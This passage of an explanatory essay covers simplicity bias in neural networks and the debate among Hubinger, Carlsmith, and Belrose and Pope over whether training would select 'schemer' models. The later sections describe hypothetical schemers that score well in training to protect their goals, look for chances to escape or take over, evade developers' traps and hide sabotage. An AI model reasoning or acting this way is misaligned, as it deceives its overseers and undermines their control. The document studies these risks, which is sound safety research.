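Mingard and his co-authors found both kinds of network by varying the spread (standard deviation) of the random parameters in tanh networks. With a spread of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely, much as in the first network in the table, and ReLU networks behaved almost identically. With a spread of 8, the networks nearly always produced complex rules, even though the researchers estimated that the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule.

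The comparison between the two spreads requires knowing how often the network produces rules of each complexity. A hundred million samples can measure that, although they can't directly measure the probability of a rule that turns up once in 10³⁸ tries.

### What the networks learn

The researchers then trained each network on the correct answers for 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes on those inputs, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target rule.

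When the target was simple, the networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors on the new inputs than those with a spread of 8. The rule that the networks with a spread of 1 learned most often was usually simpler than the target, while those with a spread of 8 usually learned rules more complex than the target. Both did badly when the target was very complex, so a preference for simple rules helps only if the right answer is fairly simple.

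In another test, the researchers discarded every learned rule above a chosen complexity limit. If the limit was lower than the target's complexity, the networks usually couldn't fit the training examples. The error on new inputs was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further made a learner with no bias toward simple rules steadily worse, because it allowed more wrong rules that fitted the examples. It made little difference to the networks with a spread of 1, which rarely learned the more complex rules.

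Earlier studies had shown that networks are biased towards simple rules and predict well, but couldn't change the bias to see whether the predictions got worse. Changing the spread makes that test possible. But increasing the spread also makes a tanh network more sensitive to small changes in its input, so the experiment can't fully separate a bias towards simple rules from a bias towards giving similar inputs the same answer.

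The pattern also appeared on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). The researchers trained tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. A larger spread and more layers each led to more errors on new images. When the researchers made the digit task more complex by corrupting 25% or 50% of the training labels, the networks with the stronger preference for simplicity lost much of their advantage.

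For images, they measured complexity differently, by estimating how densely the boundaries between labels are packed. The image networks were too large for the full analysis they did on the seven-digit task, so they argue from the similarity of the results that the same explanation applies.

### How much SGD adds

Counting the rules that random parameters produce reveals biases that come from the network's design, but SGD might have its own biases. To separate the two, we can consider which rule we would get if we kept drawing random parameters until they fitted all the training examples.

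Suppose 400 of a million random parameter settings fit the examples, and 300 of these carry out rule A while 100 carry out rule B. Drawing random settings until one fits would then produce rule A three times out of four. If SGD adds no preference, about 750 of 1,000 networks trained by SGD should learn rule A. In Bayesian terms, the random parameters supply the prior, and fitting the examples is the evidence.

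In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for several kinds of network, using images of digits, images of clothing, and film reviews. Drawing random parameters until a network fit the data would have taken far too long, so they estimated the probabilities with an approximation for very wide networks. The two methods produced each rule with roughly the same probability.

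The 2025 experiments on seven-digit inputs are consistent with this. The researchers predicted how complex the learned rules would be without using any information about SGD. They multiplied the probability that a random network produces a rule of a given complexity by the chance that such a rule fits the training examples. For instance, a rule that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 randomly chosen examples about once in 850 tries. Although they used only the five most accurate rules at each level of complexity, their predictions were close to the results of SGD for three targets and several training set sizes.

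If trained networks tend to find simple rules, these results suggest that the main cause is the network's design and how its parameters map to rules. A simple rule corresponds to a larger share of the possible parameter settings than a complex one, so both random sampling and SGD are more likely to reach it.

But the match is only approximate. Mingard and colleagues cite work in which changing the number of examples SGD uses at each step altered accuracy by up to 5%. They also cite several studies in which SGD learned simpler patterns before more complex ones, which can't happen when parameters are sampled all at once. The approximation for very wide networks also leaves out feature learning, in which a network develops new internal representations of its inputs during training.

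### The Levin bound

A theorem that Levin proved in 1974 offers a possible explanation of why random parameters favour simple rules. For a universal machine fed random bits, it states that the probability of an output x is at least 2^(−K(x)), and at most a constant factor more than that. Later researchers adapted the upper limit to other processes that turn random inputs into outputs. For a neural network it becomes:

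P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

K(f) is now the true Kolmogorov complexity of the rule f, and c depends on the network but not on the rule. The proof uses the link between probability and code length:

1. Take the probabilities with which the network, given random parameters, produces each rule.
2. Build the code that matches them, so that a rule of probability P(f) gets a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) digits.
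3. Write a program that contains a description of the network and the codeword for f. The program reconstructs the code, looks up the codeword and prints f.
4. This program is about −log₂ P(f) + c digits long, where c is the length of everything except the codeword. The shortest program for f can't be longer, so K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + c. Rearranging this gives the bound.

The proof assumes that the parameters can take only finitely many values, which is true of numbers stored in a computer.

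### Whether the bound is empty

Carlsmith says that a summary he read made the bound seem "fairly vacuous". The proof works for any distribution over parameters, and a rule that takes up more of the distribution is easier to encode once the distribution is known. On this reading, the bound is only about trivial simplicity. He compares the bound to the proof that very long programs must be improbable under any prior.

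The bound also holds for a network that is equally likely to produce any rule, because a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ for each rule is within the limit. In the post, Mingard accepts that an upper limit doesn't guarantee that probability falls exponentially as complexity rises, but replies that experiments and a few theoretical results indicate that the bound holds for neural networks and is "non-vacuous". Carlsmith writes that he doesn't yet understand how the theorem is non-trivial, though he notes that Mingard considers it so.

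The constant c helps to settle how much of the charge is right. Suppose we fix an ordinary universal machine in advance, and a network takes 500 bits to describe on it. Then the network can't give any particular rule of complexity 10,000 a probability above 2⁻⁹⁵⁰⁰, which is a real restriction. We could invent a distribution that gives such a rule a probability of 1/2, but describing it would take about 10,000 bits, so its c would be much larger. The theorem holds for every distribution only because c can differ between distributions.

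For the seven-digit task, however, the same 500 bits would make the bound useless. Each rule is a string of 128 digits, so its Kolmogorov complexity on an ordinary machine is usually not much more than 128 bits. For a rule of complexity 128, the bound would be 2^(−128 + 500) = 2^372, which excludes nothing because no probability is greater than 1. The pattern the researchers measured therefore doesn't follow from the theorem unless the network has a very short description.

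We could make c small by choosing a universal machine with the network built in. But rules the network often produces would then have short programs only because we chose that machine, and Carlsmith's charge would be correct.

The theorem implies only that a rule that appears very often must be fairly simple; a simple rule can still be rare.

Carlsmith finds the experiments "more substantive and interesting" because they use practical measures such as Lempel–Ziv complexity. The researchers didn't derive these scores from the network's probabilities, so the two could have turned out to be unrelated. In the tanh networks with a spread of 8, the relationship is too weak to make a typical rule simple, which we could not have learned from the theorem alone. In a comment on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, the post's author agrees that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure here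 and says he discusses it only because of the Levin bound.

### One compression method or a universal prior

The 2025 paper suggests there may be fruitful links between these results and Solomonoff induction. Its supplementary material notes "an interesting qualitative similarity", which is that both methods retain every hypothesis and give exponentially more weight to the simple ones.

Sterkenburg objected to this comparison in 2026. He accepts that some networks, in some circumstances, have a prior that resembles the distribution matching a popular compression algorithm, and he finds this interesting and possibly significant. But he doesn't think it is useful, or perhaps even meaningful, to treat that prior as a stand-in for "the" universal prior. Every predictor has a matching code, so finding one that fits neural networks only identifies a particular inductive bias. We still have to ask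 which kinds of data that bias suits.

The Lempel–Ziv scores also depend on a choice of language, because they change with the order in which we list the inputs. Take the rule "answer 1 if most of the seven digits are 1s". If we list the inputs by how many 1s they contain, the answers are 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, a very simple string. If we list them in numerical order, the same answers form a much more complicated string, so the rule gets a different score even though the network is the same.

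Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that listing the inputs in a much more complex order would change the scores, but they argue that such an order wouldn't capture the data's true complexity, because describing the order would take extra bits. That is a good reason to reject a random order. But "list the inputs by how many 1s they contain" is also a short instruction, and we can't say exactly how many extra bits it requires without choosing a language.

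Their stronger reply is that other measures give similar results. For rules on binary inputs, Lempel–Ziv complexity correlates well with the number of operations needed to write the rule as a logical expression. It also correlates with the density of boundaries between different answers. So the finding doesn't depend on the details of one compression algorithm, and Sterkenburg allows that it may hold for a class of such algorithms.

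Still, agreement among these measures doesn't make the prior universal. A neural network is computable, so its prior can't equal the universal distribution. The measures may all give low scores to rules that treat similar inputs alike, which would be a specific preference that many compression methods happen to share. The researchers say that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet compared the measures in this way on popular image datasets.

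### Where the preference weakens or fails

The bias toward simple rules fails most clearly in deep tanh networks whose parameters have a large spread. Signals from two slightly different inputs become less alike with each layer, until the network's outputs are unrelated. Researchers call this the chaotic regime. Mingard and colleagues prove that as the spread and the number of layers grow without limit in a very wide network, every rule becomes equally probable. People don't usually train networks with such settings, and ReLU networks have no chaotic regime of this kind. But the result shows that neural networks aren't always biased toward simple rules.

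Ordinary settings can also make particular simple rules rare. The researchers tested two rules on five-digit inputs. The first, "copy the fourth digit", produces the pattern 0011 repeated eight times. The second, "answer 1 if the last two digits are the same", produces 1001 repeated eight times. Both are short to describe, but the second never appeared in 100 million random samples.

The second rule's absence from the sample shows that it lacks the large advantage we would expect if low complexity were enough to make a rule common. It doesn't show that the rule is less probable than average, because there are about 4.3 billion rules for five-digit inputs and a sampler with no preference would probably have missed it too. The researchers mention an argument that rules like this have a small total probability. That makes them rare as outputs of a random network, but not necessarily among the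 tasks people care about.

Parity is a harder case. The rule is "answer 1 if the number of 1s is odd", which takes one short line in most programming languages. Changing any single digit of the input reverses the answer, so a network that usually gives similar inputs the same answer will tend to get new examples wrong. In the researchers' tests, trained networks could do worse on parity than guessing. If we measured complexity by program length in an ordinary language, parity would therefore be a clear exception to the claim that networks favour simple rules.

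The preference for simplicity can also be too strong. The same researchers cite arguments that networks sometimes miss subtle features of their data because they learn a simpler pattern instead. In shortcut learning, for instance, a network relies on an easy clue that works on the training examples but fails elsewhere.

Most of these experiments use small networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, and the researchers say that tasks with continuous outputs need further study. There is some evidence about transformers, the type of network behind large language models. In 2022 Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues studied their bias toward simplicity, measuring a rule's complexity by how sensitive it is to changes in its input. This measure again correlated well with other measures of complexity.

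But large language models also go through far more training than these small networks, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* suggests that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds. To the extent this is true, the rules that random parameters produce are a poorer guide to what such a model will learn.

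## The simplicity argument that training would select schemers

The simplicity argument for scheming is about the complexity of goals, whereas the experiments on small networks measured the complexity of rules for labelling inputs. If training favours simple algorithms, it may favour a model that has a simple goal of its own and behaves well only as a means to it. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger set out a detailed version of this argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), and Carlsmith examined it the following year.

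### What counts as a schemer

Hubinger borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A child inherits a large business and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates are saints, who really want to help. Others are sycophants, who want to please the child and will follow the letter of any instruction. Still others are schemers, who want to use the business for their own purposes and act helpful until they control it. All three types may make an equally good impression when they apply.

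*Scheming AIs* defines situational awareness as a model's understanding of the process that is training it. A model is training-gaming if it uses that understanding to aim for a high reward, the score that SGD uses to adjust its parameters. A schemer is a model that does this specifically to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. In the most common story, the model expects SGD to change its goals if it scores badly, so it scores well to protect them until it can escape human control or join in a takeover.

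This definition concerns a model's reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* distinguishes it from a second use of "schemer", for models that eventually take substantial action to gain long-term power over their developers. The simplicity argument is about training-time schemers.

### Four kinds of model that score well

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in a game. Each game is an episode, the period over which training directly pushes the model to do well. Carlsmith compares four classes of model that could all earn a high reward.

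| Class | What the model pursues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | The specified goal, which is the thing developers reward | Gold coins in this episode |
| Misgeneralised non-training-gamer | A different goal that earns the same reward in training | Anything gold in this episode, when coins were the only gold objects |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | The reward itself | A high score in this episode |
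| Schemer | Something beyond the episode, which power would help it get | Paperclips for all time |

If the developers later added gold bars to the game, the misgeneralised model might collect those and lose reward. The schemer would keep collecting coins as long as a high score served its plan. But during the original training all four models collect coins, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one SGD produced. Hubinger concludes that we have to look at the inductive biases of training.

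### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger considers two accounts of those biases. In the first, the final model depends heavily on the route that training takes, such as whether the model learns about its own training before or after its goals settle. In the second, training produces much the same model whatever route it takes, and general properties like simplicity and speed determine which model that is. The simplicity argument belongs to the second account, which Hubinger leaned slightly towards in 2022, partly because Mingard and colleagues had found that SGD and random sampling produce similar results.

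He introduces the argument with three people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to find out what it says and do it. Blaise Pascal would rather do something else, perhaps mathematics, but he follows it to avoid hell. Pascal's reason works equally well for someone who would rather paint or collect stamps, so there are far more possible Pascals than possible Luthers, and only one Jesus. Jesus and Luther stand for two kinds of aligned model, and Pascal for a schemer.

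The more exact version runs as follows:

1. SGD favours models whose algorithms have short code.
2. We can divide that code into a world model (what the model knows about how the world works), a procedure for finding good plans, and a goal.
3. Every model that scores well on hard tasks needs roughly the same world model and the same procedure, so only the goals differ much in length.
4. An aligned model's code has to specify what the developers want, or a reliable way of finding out. The more complicated their wishes, the more code this takes.
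5. A schemer can have any long-term goal, so SGD can use whichever has the shortest code.
6. If what the developers want is complicated enough, the simplest schemer therefore has shorter code than the simplest aligned model.

For example, suppose the world model and planning procedure together take a billion bits, the developers' goal takes 300, and the simplest long-term goal takes 40. The simplest schemer is then 260 bits shorter than the simplest aligned model. If the developers' goal took 1,000 bits instead, the schemer's would still take 40, and the gap would be 960 bits.

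The argument is much weaker if developers train a model to do something simple. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and his co-authors say that the goal of predicting text is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, so simplicity may not count against an aligned model. Carlsmith adds that "get gold coins on the episode" might be simple too, and he doesn't see why predicting the next word should be much simpler than seeking reward. The argument is strongest for a goal such as "act in accordance with human values".

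### Where realism enters

The first step refers to the length of code, a measure that Carlsmith calls re-writing simplicity. To apply it, we write the algorithm that a network carries out in a language such as Python and measure the length of the program. This measure is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity and depends on the choice of language in the same way. Hubinger's conclusion compares two lengths, and the invariance theorem guarantees the same result in another language only if the lengths differ by more than the constants for those two languages.

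A simplicity realist can hope that all good languages will agree, because they track which goals are objectively simpler. Carlsmith has the impression that discussions of simplicity in computer science often assume something like this without saying so.

Hubinger himself calls his view "sort of a realist approach to Occam's razor". He means that real-world data follow a simplicity prior, and that this is why learning methods that favour simplicity do well on new cases. But as with the compressible Amazon reviews, someone can accept this without accepting simplicity realism, and we can't use it to determine which of two goals is simpler when they differ by a few dozen bits.

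A preference for simplicity helps a network predict the world if the world's patterns tend to be simple. Carlsmith points out that this explanation doesn't carry over easily to a model's goals, because unless there are objective moral truths, there is no true goal for the model to discover. The preference might still affect goals as a side effect. He compares this to a person who thinks morality isn't objective but prefers a simple moral code because simple theories have worked well on other subjects.

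Carlsmith doesn't want to assume realism, so he mostly uses parameter simplicity, which depends on how many parameters the network uses to encode an algorithm and needs no programming language. This measure also suggests why SGD could favour simplicity. A network has a limited number of parameters, so encoding one thing with fewer of them leaves more for other things that increase reward. He finds this argument more convincing than the evidence that random networks favour simple functions, which he had not studied in depth.

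Carlsmith calls parameter simplicity hazy and leaves open how to measure it. One parameter can contribute to many computations, so it may be hard to say which parameters encode a goal. The measure is also relative, since two networks might need different numbers of parameters for the same goal. But that matters less here than the choice of a programming language does, because the relevant network is the one SGD is training.

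### How many parameters a simple goal could save

Carlsmith first estimates what it costs a network to represent a complicated concept such as honesty. He takes a model like GPT-4, which he assumes has about a trillion parameters and which seems to understand a great many such concepts:

- Suppose that at most 1% of the parameters, or 10 billion, represent concepts as complex as honesty.
- Suppose that the model knows at least 10,000 of these concepts. A large dictionary has about 500,000 words, so he thinks this is conservative.
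- Dividing 10 billion by 10,000 gives at most a million parameters for each concept.

If a schemer's goal took only one parameter, the schemer would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network. The division gives an average, so honesty could take more parameters if it is unusually complex. But even if it took ten times as many, the schemer would save only about one part in 100,000 of the network.

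Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs its developers' concept of honesty in order to seem honest to them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts this and defines the relevant measure as roughly "description complexity given a good world model". So we need to know how much complexity it adds to turn a concept the model already has into its goal.

Hubinger describes a goal of this kind as containing a pointer to the part of the world model that the system should pursue. Carlsmith doubts that a more complicated concept needs a more complicated pointer. For example, wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may be a more complex concept than pleasure. But once someone has learned both concepts, it isn't obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more machinery in the brain than pursuing pleasure.

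A defender of the argument could suppose that the model stores its concepts in a numbered list, with the simplest first. If pleasure is number 15 and wabi-sabi is number 125,355, the first number takes four binary digits and the second takes 17. Carlsmith replies that this only shows what would happen if networks stored concepts in such an order, and someone would have to explain why they do.

He thinks the best version of the argument ignores how complex the concepts are. Some concepts may be easier to point to than others, whatever the reason, and schemers have more concepts to choose from. Suppose concepts are listed from easiest to hardest to point to, with the specified goal at number 12,634 and reward at number 35,364. Some goal that motivates scheming may well be among the first 100. The schemer would then save about seven bits compared with the training saint.

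His second estimate sets an upper limit on such savings. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, that could serve as goals. We could label each with a different string of 50 bits, so a reasonably efficient code needs at most 50 bits for an average concept. Carlsmith assumes that the simplest goal of a high-scoring non-schemer needs a pointer of average length, and that one parameter stores one bit. A schemer then saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He offers this as an aid to intuition and expects the details to be tricky.

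Robert Kirk made a related objection in a comment on Hubinger's post. A schemer plans to do well in training, so its world model must represent the training objective. An aligned model's goal could point to that same representation, and might then be about as simple as the simplest schemer's goal. Kirk also questions whether a model can easily acquire long-term goals, because it must first be able to represent the distant future and plan for it.

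### Whether 50 bits is a small difference

Carlsmith and Hubinger could agree that a schemer saves only 50 parameters out of a trillion and still disagree about how much that matters. If SGD produced each model with a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of its code in bits, a saving of 50 bits would make the simplest schemer about a quadrillion times as likely as the simplest non-schemer. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to be assuming something like this, but doesn't take it for granted himself. On his own account, simplicity matters mainly because it frees parameters that can be used to earn more reward, and 50 extra parameters would add almost none.

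Hubinger leaves the size of the gap open. He describes developers as some number of bits "underwater", meaning they have to add that much pressure against scheming to offset what training favours. He thinks a fairly simple technique, such as combining several models, might be enough if the number is ten, but developers may have to redesign training if it is 10,000.

These figures also show how sensitive a ranking by re-writing simplicity would be to the choice of language. We can combine Carlsmith's second estimate with the invariance theorem, which he doesn't do himself, if we treat his 50 bits as bits of code. A change of language could then reverse the order of two goals if it shifted the difference in their code lengths by more than 50 bits. In this invented example, language A has built-in terms for chemistry, and language B has built-in terms for what people ask for.

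| Goal | Bits in language A | Bits in language B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise hydrogen (a schemer's goal) | 10 | 40 |
| Follow the user's instructions | 60 | 30 |

In language A the schemer's goal is 50 bits shorter than the aligned model's, and in language B it is 10 bits longer. If SGD followed the 2⁻ᴸ rule, someone measuring in A would put the odds at a quadrillion to one for the schemer, while someone measuring in B would put them at about 1,000 to one for the aligned model. But changing the language doesn't affect SGD, so at least one of them is wrong about what training will produce.

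A shift of 60 bits is small compared with Tromp's 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck. But an interpreter's length only limits how much description lengths can change, and a new language might lengthen both goals' descriptions equally, keeping their order. So the theorem allows the ranking to reverse but doesn't show that it would. A defender of the argument would have to show that all reasonable languages agree to within 50 bits, or that SGD's own bias matches a particular language.

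Realism about simplicity would not close this gap. Even if one goal were objectively simpler, simplicity as measured in Python would have to match the objective facts to within 50 bits, and so would SGD's bias toward simplicity. Parameter simplicity avoids the choice of language, but we can't apply it by reading two goals in English and judging which is simpler. Carlsmith accepts that our intuitions about which concepts are simple no longer help when the question is how easily a network can repurpose a concept.

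### Many schemers or simple schemers

When people say that schemers are simple, they may mean either that a schemer is the most likely result of training or that a schemer's algorithm is short. Suppose 1,000 possible models score well, SGD is equally likely to select each one, and 990 of them are schemers. The hypothesis "SGD selects a schemer" then has a probability of 99%, but it is simple only in the trivial sense that it is likely.

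We can't infer anything about any particular model's algorithm from the probability. Each of the 990 schemers might use 1,000 parameters for its goal, and each of the ten non-schemers only 900. A preference for parameter simplicity would then favor the non-schemers, even though there are more schemers. To assess the substantive claim, we have to compare the algorithms.

Hubinger uses both ideas. He first counts the possible Pascals, then compares the simplest goal in each class, reasoning that under a simplicity prior the simplest member approximates the whole class well. Carlsmith suspects that some people who call schemers' goals simple only mean that there are so many of these goals that SGD can reach one with little work. He compares this to calling a gas "simpler" when it is spread through a box than when it is all in one corner, because spreading it out usually takes less work. He thinks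 this just restates the counting argument that we should expect SGD to select a schemer because more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers than not.

The number of possible schemer goals can indirectly support the substantive claim. If one goal in 1,000 is unusually easy for a network to encode, a million possible schemer goals would include about 1,000 of these, while ten possible non-schemer goals would probably include none. This is the reasoning behind step 5, but unlike the counting argument, it requires SGD to favour goals that are easy to encode.

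In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith gives the counting argument more weight than the simplicity argument, but he rejects its strict form, which treats every high-scoring model as equally likely. Someone whose neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for each Mexican one may still eat at the Mexican one because he prefers the food, and SGD might likewise favour one class of model over another. Carlsmith keeps what he calls a hazy version of the argument: there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope later criticised the counting argument as a whole.

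He also warns that schemers' advantage in numbers might be easy to overcome. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of SGD at least halved the number of remaining goals. A hundred extra steps would then cancel the advantage, and he has heard that training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

### The extra reasoning that scheming requires

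Hubinger's comparison assumes that the models differ only in their goals. Carlsmith doubts this, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning:

- It has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal.
- It has to keep checking whether it could now escape or take over, and avoid being fooled by traps that its developers set.
- If it also sabotages their work in the meantime, it has to plan the sabotage and hide it.

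This reasoning might need parameters of its own, which would reduce or cancel the advantage of a simpler goal. When asked about this, Hubinger distinguished a model's weights from its activations, the temporary values it calculates while processing an input. He said that a schemer works out as it runs what its developers want, so it needs more computation but not a longer description.

Even if extra computation is scheming's only disadvantage, Carlsmith thinks it probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can perform fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If a schemer uses ten of those steps to decide to do well in training, it loses about 0.1% of the computation it could have used to earn reward. By his first estimate, its simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. As a percentage, the computation lost is about 1,000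 times the parameters saved.

He calls this an initial and hazy calculation. A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, or store the conclusion instead of deriving it again. Computation and parameters are also different resources, so a bigger percentage of one needn't matter more than a smaller percentage of the other. But he would find it strange if such a tiny saving in parameters outweighed the extra computation.

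Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but expects speed to matter little. He cites an experiment with translation models in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data. He concludes that a strong preference for speed makes models generalise badly, so developers will move away from it as they try to build better ones. Carlsmith replies that if scheming loses much more in speed than it gains in simplicity, training would favour non-schemers even if speed mattered only somewhat.

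### Odd goals and unbounded searches

We can also test the simplicity argument by asking which goals it predicts. Suppose that SGD selects very strongly for simple goals, that it favours schemers for this reason, and that the route training takes doesn't matter. Then we should expect a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal. If that goal were to maximise hydrogen, training a model to collect gold coins would produce a schemer with the hydrogen goal, even if hydrogen had never come up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the route training takes. Most stories about schemers involve goals with some connection to training, such as getting gold things for all time.

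A defender could reply that concepts become easier to use as goals when they matter during training. "Threat" seems a simpler idea to us than "hydrogen", plausibly because our ancestors often had to deal with threats. But the concepts that matter most in training are the specified goal and the reward, so the same effect would make the goals of non-schemers simpler too. Schemers would keep an advantage only if some other prominent concept were simpler still.

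Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken the usual motive for scheming. A model with a fairly simple goal might perform well in training to protect that goal, but this doesn't work if SGD keeps replacing the goal with simpler ones. Hubinger suggested in discussion that the model could reason that it might be the one the inductive biases favour, and so should score well just in case. Carlsmith answers that a model has no reason to think so if it can tell that its goal isn't the simplest.

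A more speculative argument replaces SGD with a search through all possible programs for the shortest one that gives some required output, however long it takes to run. That program might simulate a universe with very simple physics. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes how agents with their own goals could evolve in such a universe and gradually come to control the program's output. If they understood that someone outside was using the output, they might supply the right answers for now as part of a plan to break out, so the search would have found a schemer. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives some credence, with many reservations, to the related claim that such agents could influence the universal distribution. Carlsmith thinks these arguments deserve little weight, if any, and sets them aside. SGD adjusts a network of fixed size that has to produce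 each answer quickly, and simulating a universe until life evolves would take far too long.

### Carlsmith's verdict

Carlsmith concludes that, other things being equal, schemers can probably have simpler goals than the other three classes. But he thinks the difference may be quite small once a model has a good world model, and he is suspicious of the "theoretical baggage" in some versions of the argument. His best guess is that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal. He adds that both effects could easily be too small to matter compared with developers' choices, such as how early they stop training.

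He still takes scheming seriously. In *Scheming AIs* he puts the probability at about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, if the model is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. He bases that figure much more on the hazy counting argument than on simplicity. Hubinger was far more worried in 2022. In a comment on his post, he put the probability of schemers at about 80% if reinforcement learning (training by reward) in complex environments turned out to be the first route to transformative AI, though he asked readers not to take his numbers too seriously. The simplicity argument isn't his only reason for pessimism. He also expects schemers if the result of training depends heavily on the path it takes, because he thinks SGD could then raise a model's reward quickly just by making its existing goals long-term.

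## Objections to the scheming argument, and evidence from trained models

Carlsmith bases his 25% estimate mostly on the many ways a model could become a schemer. Belrose and Pope think the number of ways is no evidence that it will. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Why counting would predict that networks never generalise

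Belrose and Pope start with a parody of the counting argument. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A network that generalises has to give the right answers to new inputs, whereas one that overfits can answer them in almost any way. So there are far more ways to overfit, and by the reasoning of the counting argument SGD should nearly always produce a network that does.

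They apply this to an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add two four-digit numbers using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. There are 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits. The share of these functions that also get more than half of the other pairs right was too small for standard software to calculate. If all these functions were equally probable, the network would have failed on new problems, but it generalised. The parody also implies that larger networks should overfit more, because they can represent more functions, but in practice wider networks usually generalise better.

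Networks can represent the bad functions, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed by rewarding networks for doing badly on a set of held-out examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Many of them had parameters close to those that SGD normally finds. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, while nearby parameter settings scored below 53% on a task where guessing gives 50%. SGD avoids the bad networks even though they are more numerous.

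### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice only because people design them to land on each side equally often.

The principle also gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. The probability of a schemer is 1/2 if we divide trained models into schemers and non-schemers, 1/4 if we use Carlsmith's four classes of model, and close to 1 if we count individual goals. The principle gives no basis for choosing among these divisions, and the same problem arises with the choice of a universal machine.

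Carlsmith prefers his hazy version of the argument, which doesn't rely on the strict principle. Belrose and Pope answer that there is a hazy argument for overfitting too, and that its conclusion is also false.

In a comment on their post, Carlsmith accepts that his reasoning would have led him to give overfitting a substantial probability before he saw any evidence, but he doesn't think this would have been a mistake. If we know only that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. Then we learn that he played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure, but that tells us little about what he likes to eat.

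The success of neural networks would count against scheming if SGD favoured a property that schemers lack but that non-schemers share with networks that generalise well. Carlsmith says he hasn't yet heard a good candidate for this property. The most obvious candidate is simplicity, but the worry is that simplicity favours schemers.

He also asks what Belrose and Pope would say about a murder in a town of a thousand people. Nobody designed the town to work like a die, but we are still tempted to spread our suspicion across the residents. One of the two replied that a detective would do better to use demographic information, and that counting people makes sense because we care about which individual gets convicted. We have no similar basis for counting goals. For instance, "get gold things" could count as one goal, or as a separate goal for each date on which the model might stop.

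The murder case is a poor guide to scheming in this respect. The hazy argument is a reason not to dismiss schemers, but it is hard to see how it could support a specific figure such as 25%.

### Whether a network has a slot for its goal

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, someone could use this restriction to defend counting goals rather than functions. Belrose and Pope doubt that goals explain behaviour. They reject what they call goal realism, the view that a model has a goal in a separate "slot" and general machinery that would pursue whatever goal we put there. (This is unrelated to simplicity realism.) They think a model learns many habits for different situations, and that a goal is just our summary of the resulting behaviour.

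One of their reasons is that machinery that could pursue any goal would be inefficient, because it would have to store information that is useless for its current goal and couldn't take shortcuts suited to that goal. Training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separate, reusable parts.

They also argue that an internal score need not be a goal that the whole system pursues. They imagine a hospital planning system that gets many possible plans from a language model, estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If it considered enough plans, it might pick one that fools the estimator, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. But they see no reason to expect it to blackmail the hospital's administrators.

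This objection could undermine the second step of Hubinger's argument, which divides a model's code into knowledge, planning and a goal. Without that division, there is no separate goal whose length SGD could reduce. Hubinger could still compare the lengths of whole algorithms, but he could no longer assume that everything except the goal takes about the same amount of code in each one.

Carlsmith replies that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour. He might buy a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York and can represent how the ticket will get him there. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a weaker sense. His example is a good reason to think a mind can represent a goal, but it doesn't show that we could replace the goal without changing anything else, which is what the comparison of lengths requires.

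### Weighting the count by program length

The original overfitting parody doesn't apply to Hubinger's argument, because he expects SGD to favour models with short code rather than treating every function as equally probable. To see what difference this makes, we can give each program a prior probability that halves with each extra digit.

If a program gets at least half of all addition problems wrong, the probability that it gets 992 randomly chosen training problems all right is at most 2⁻⁹⁹². The expected total weight of the bad programs that survive training is therefore at most 2⁻⁹⁹². If a correct program for addition has 300 digits, its weight is 2⁻³⁰⁰, which is at least 2⁶⁹² times that expected total.

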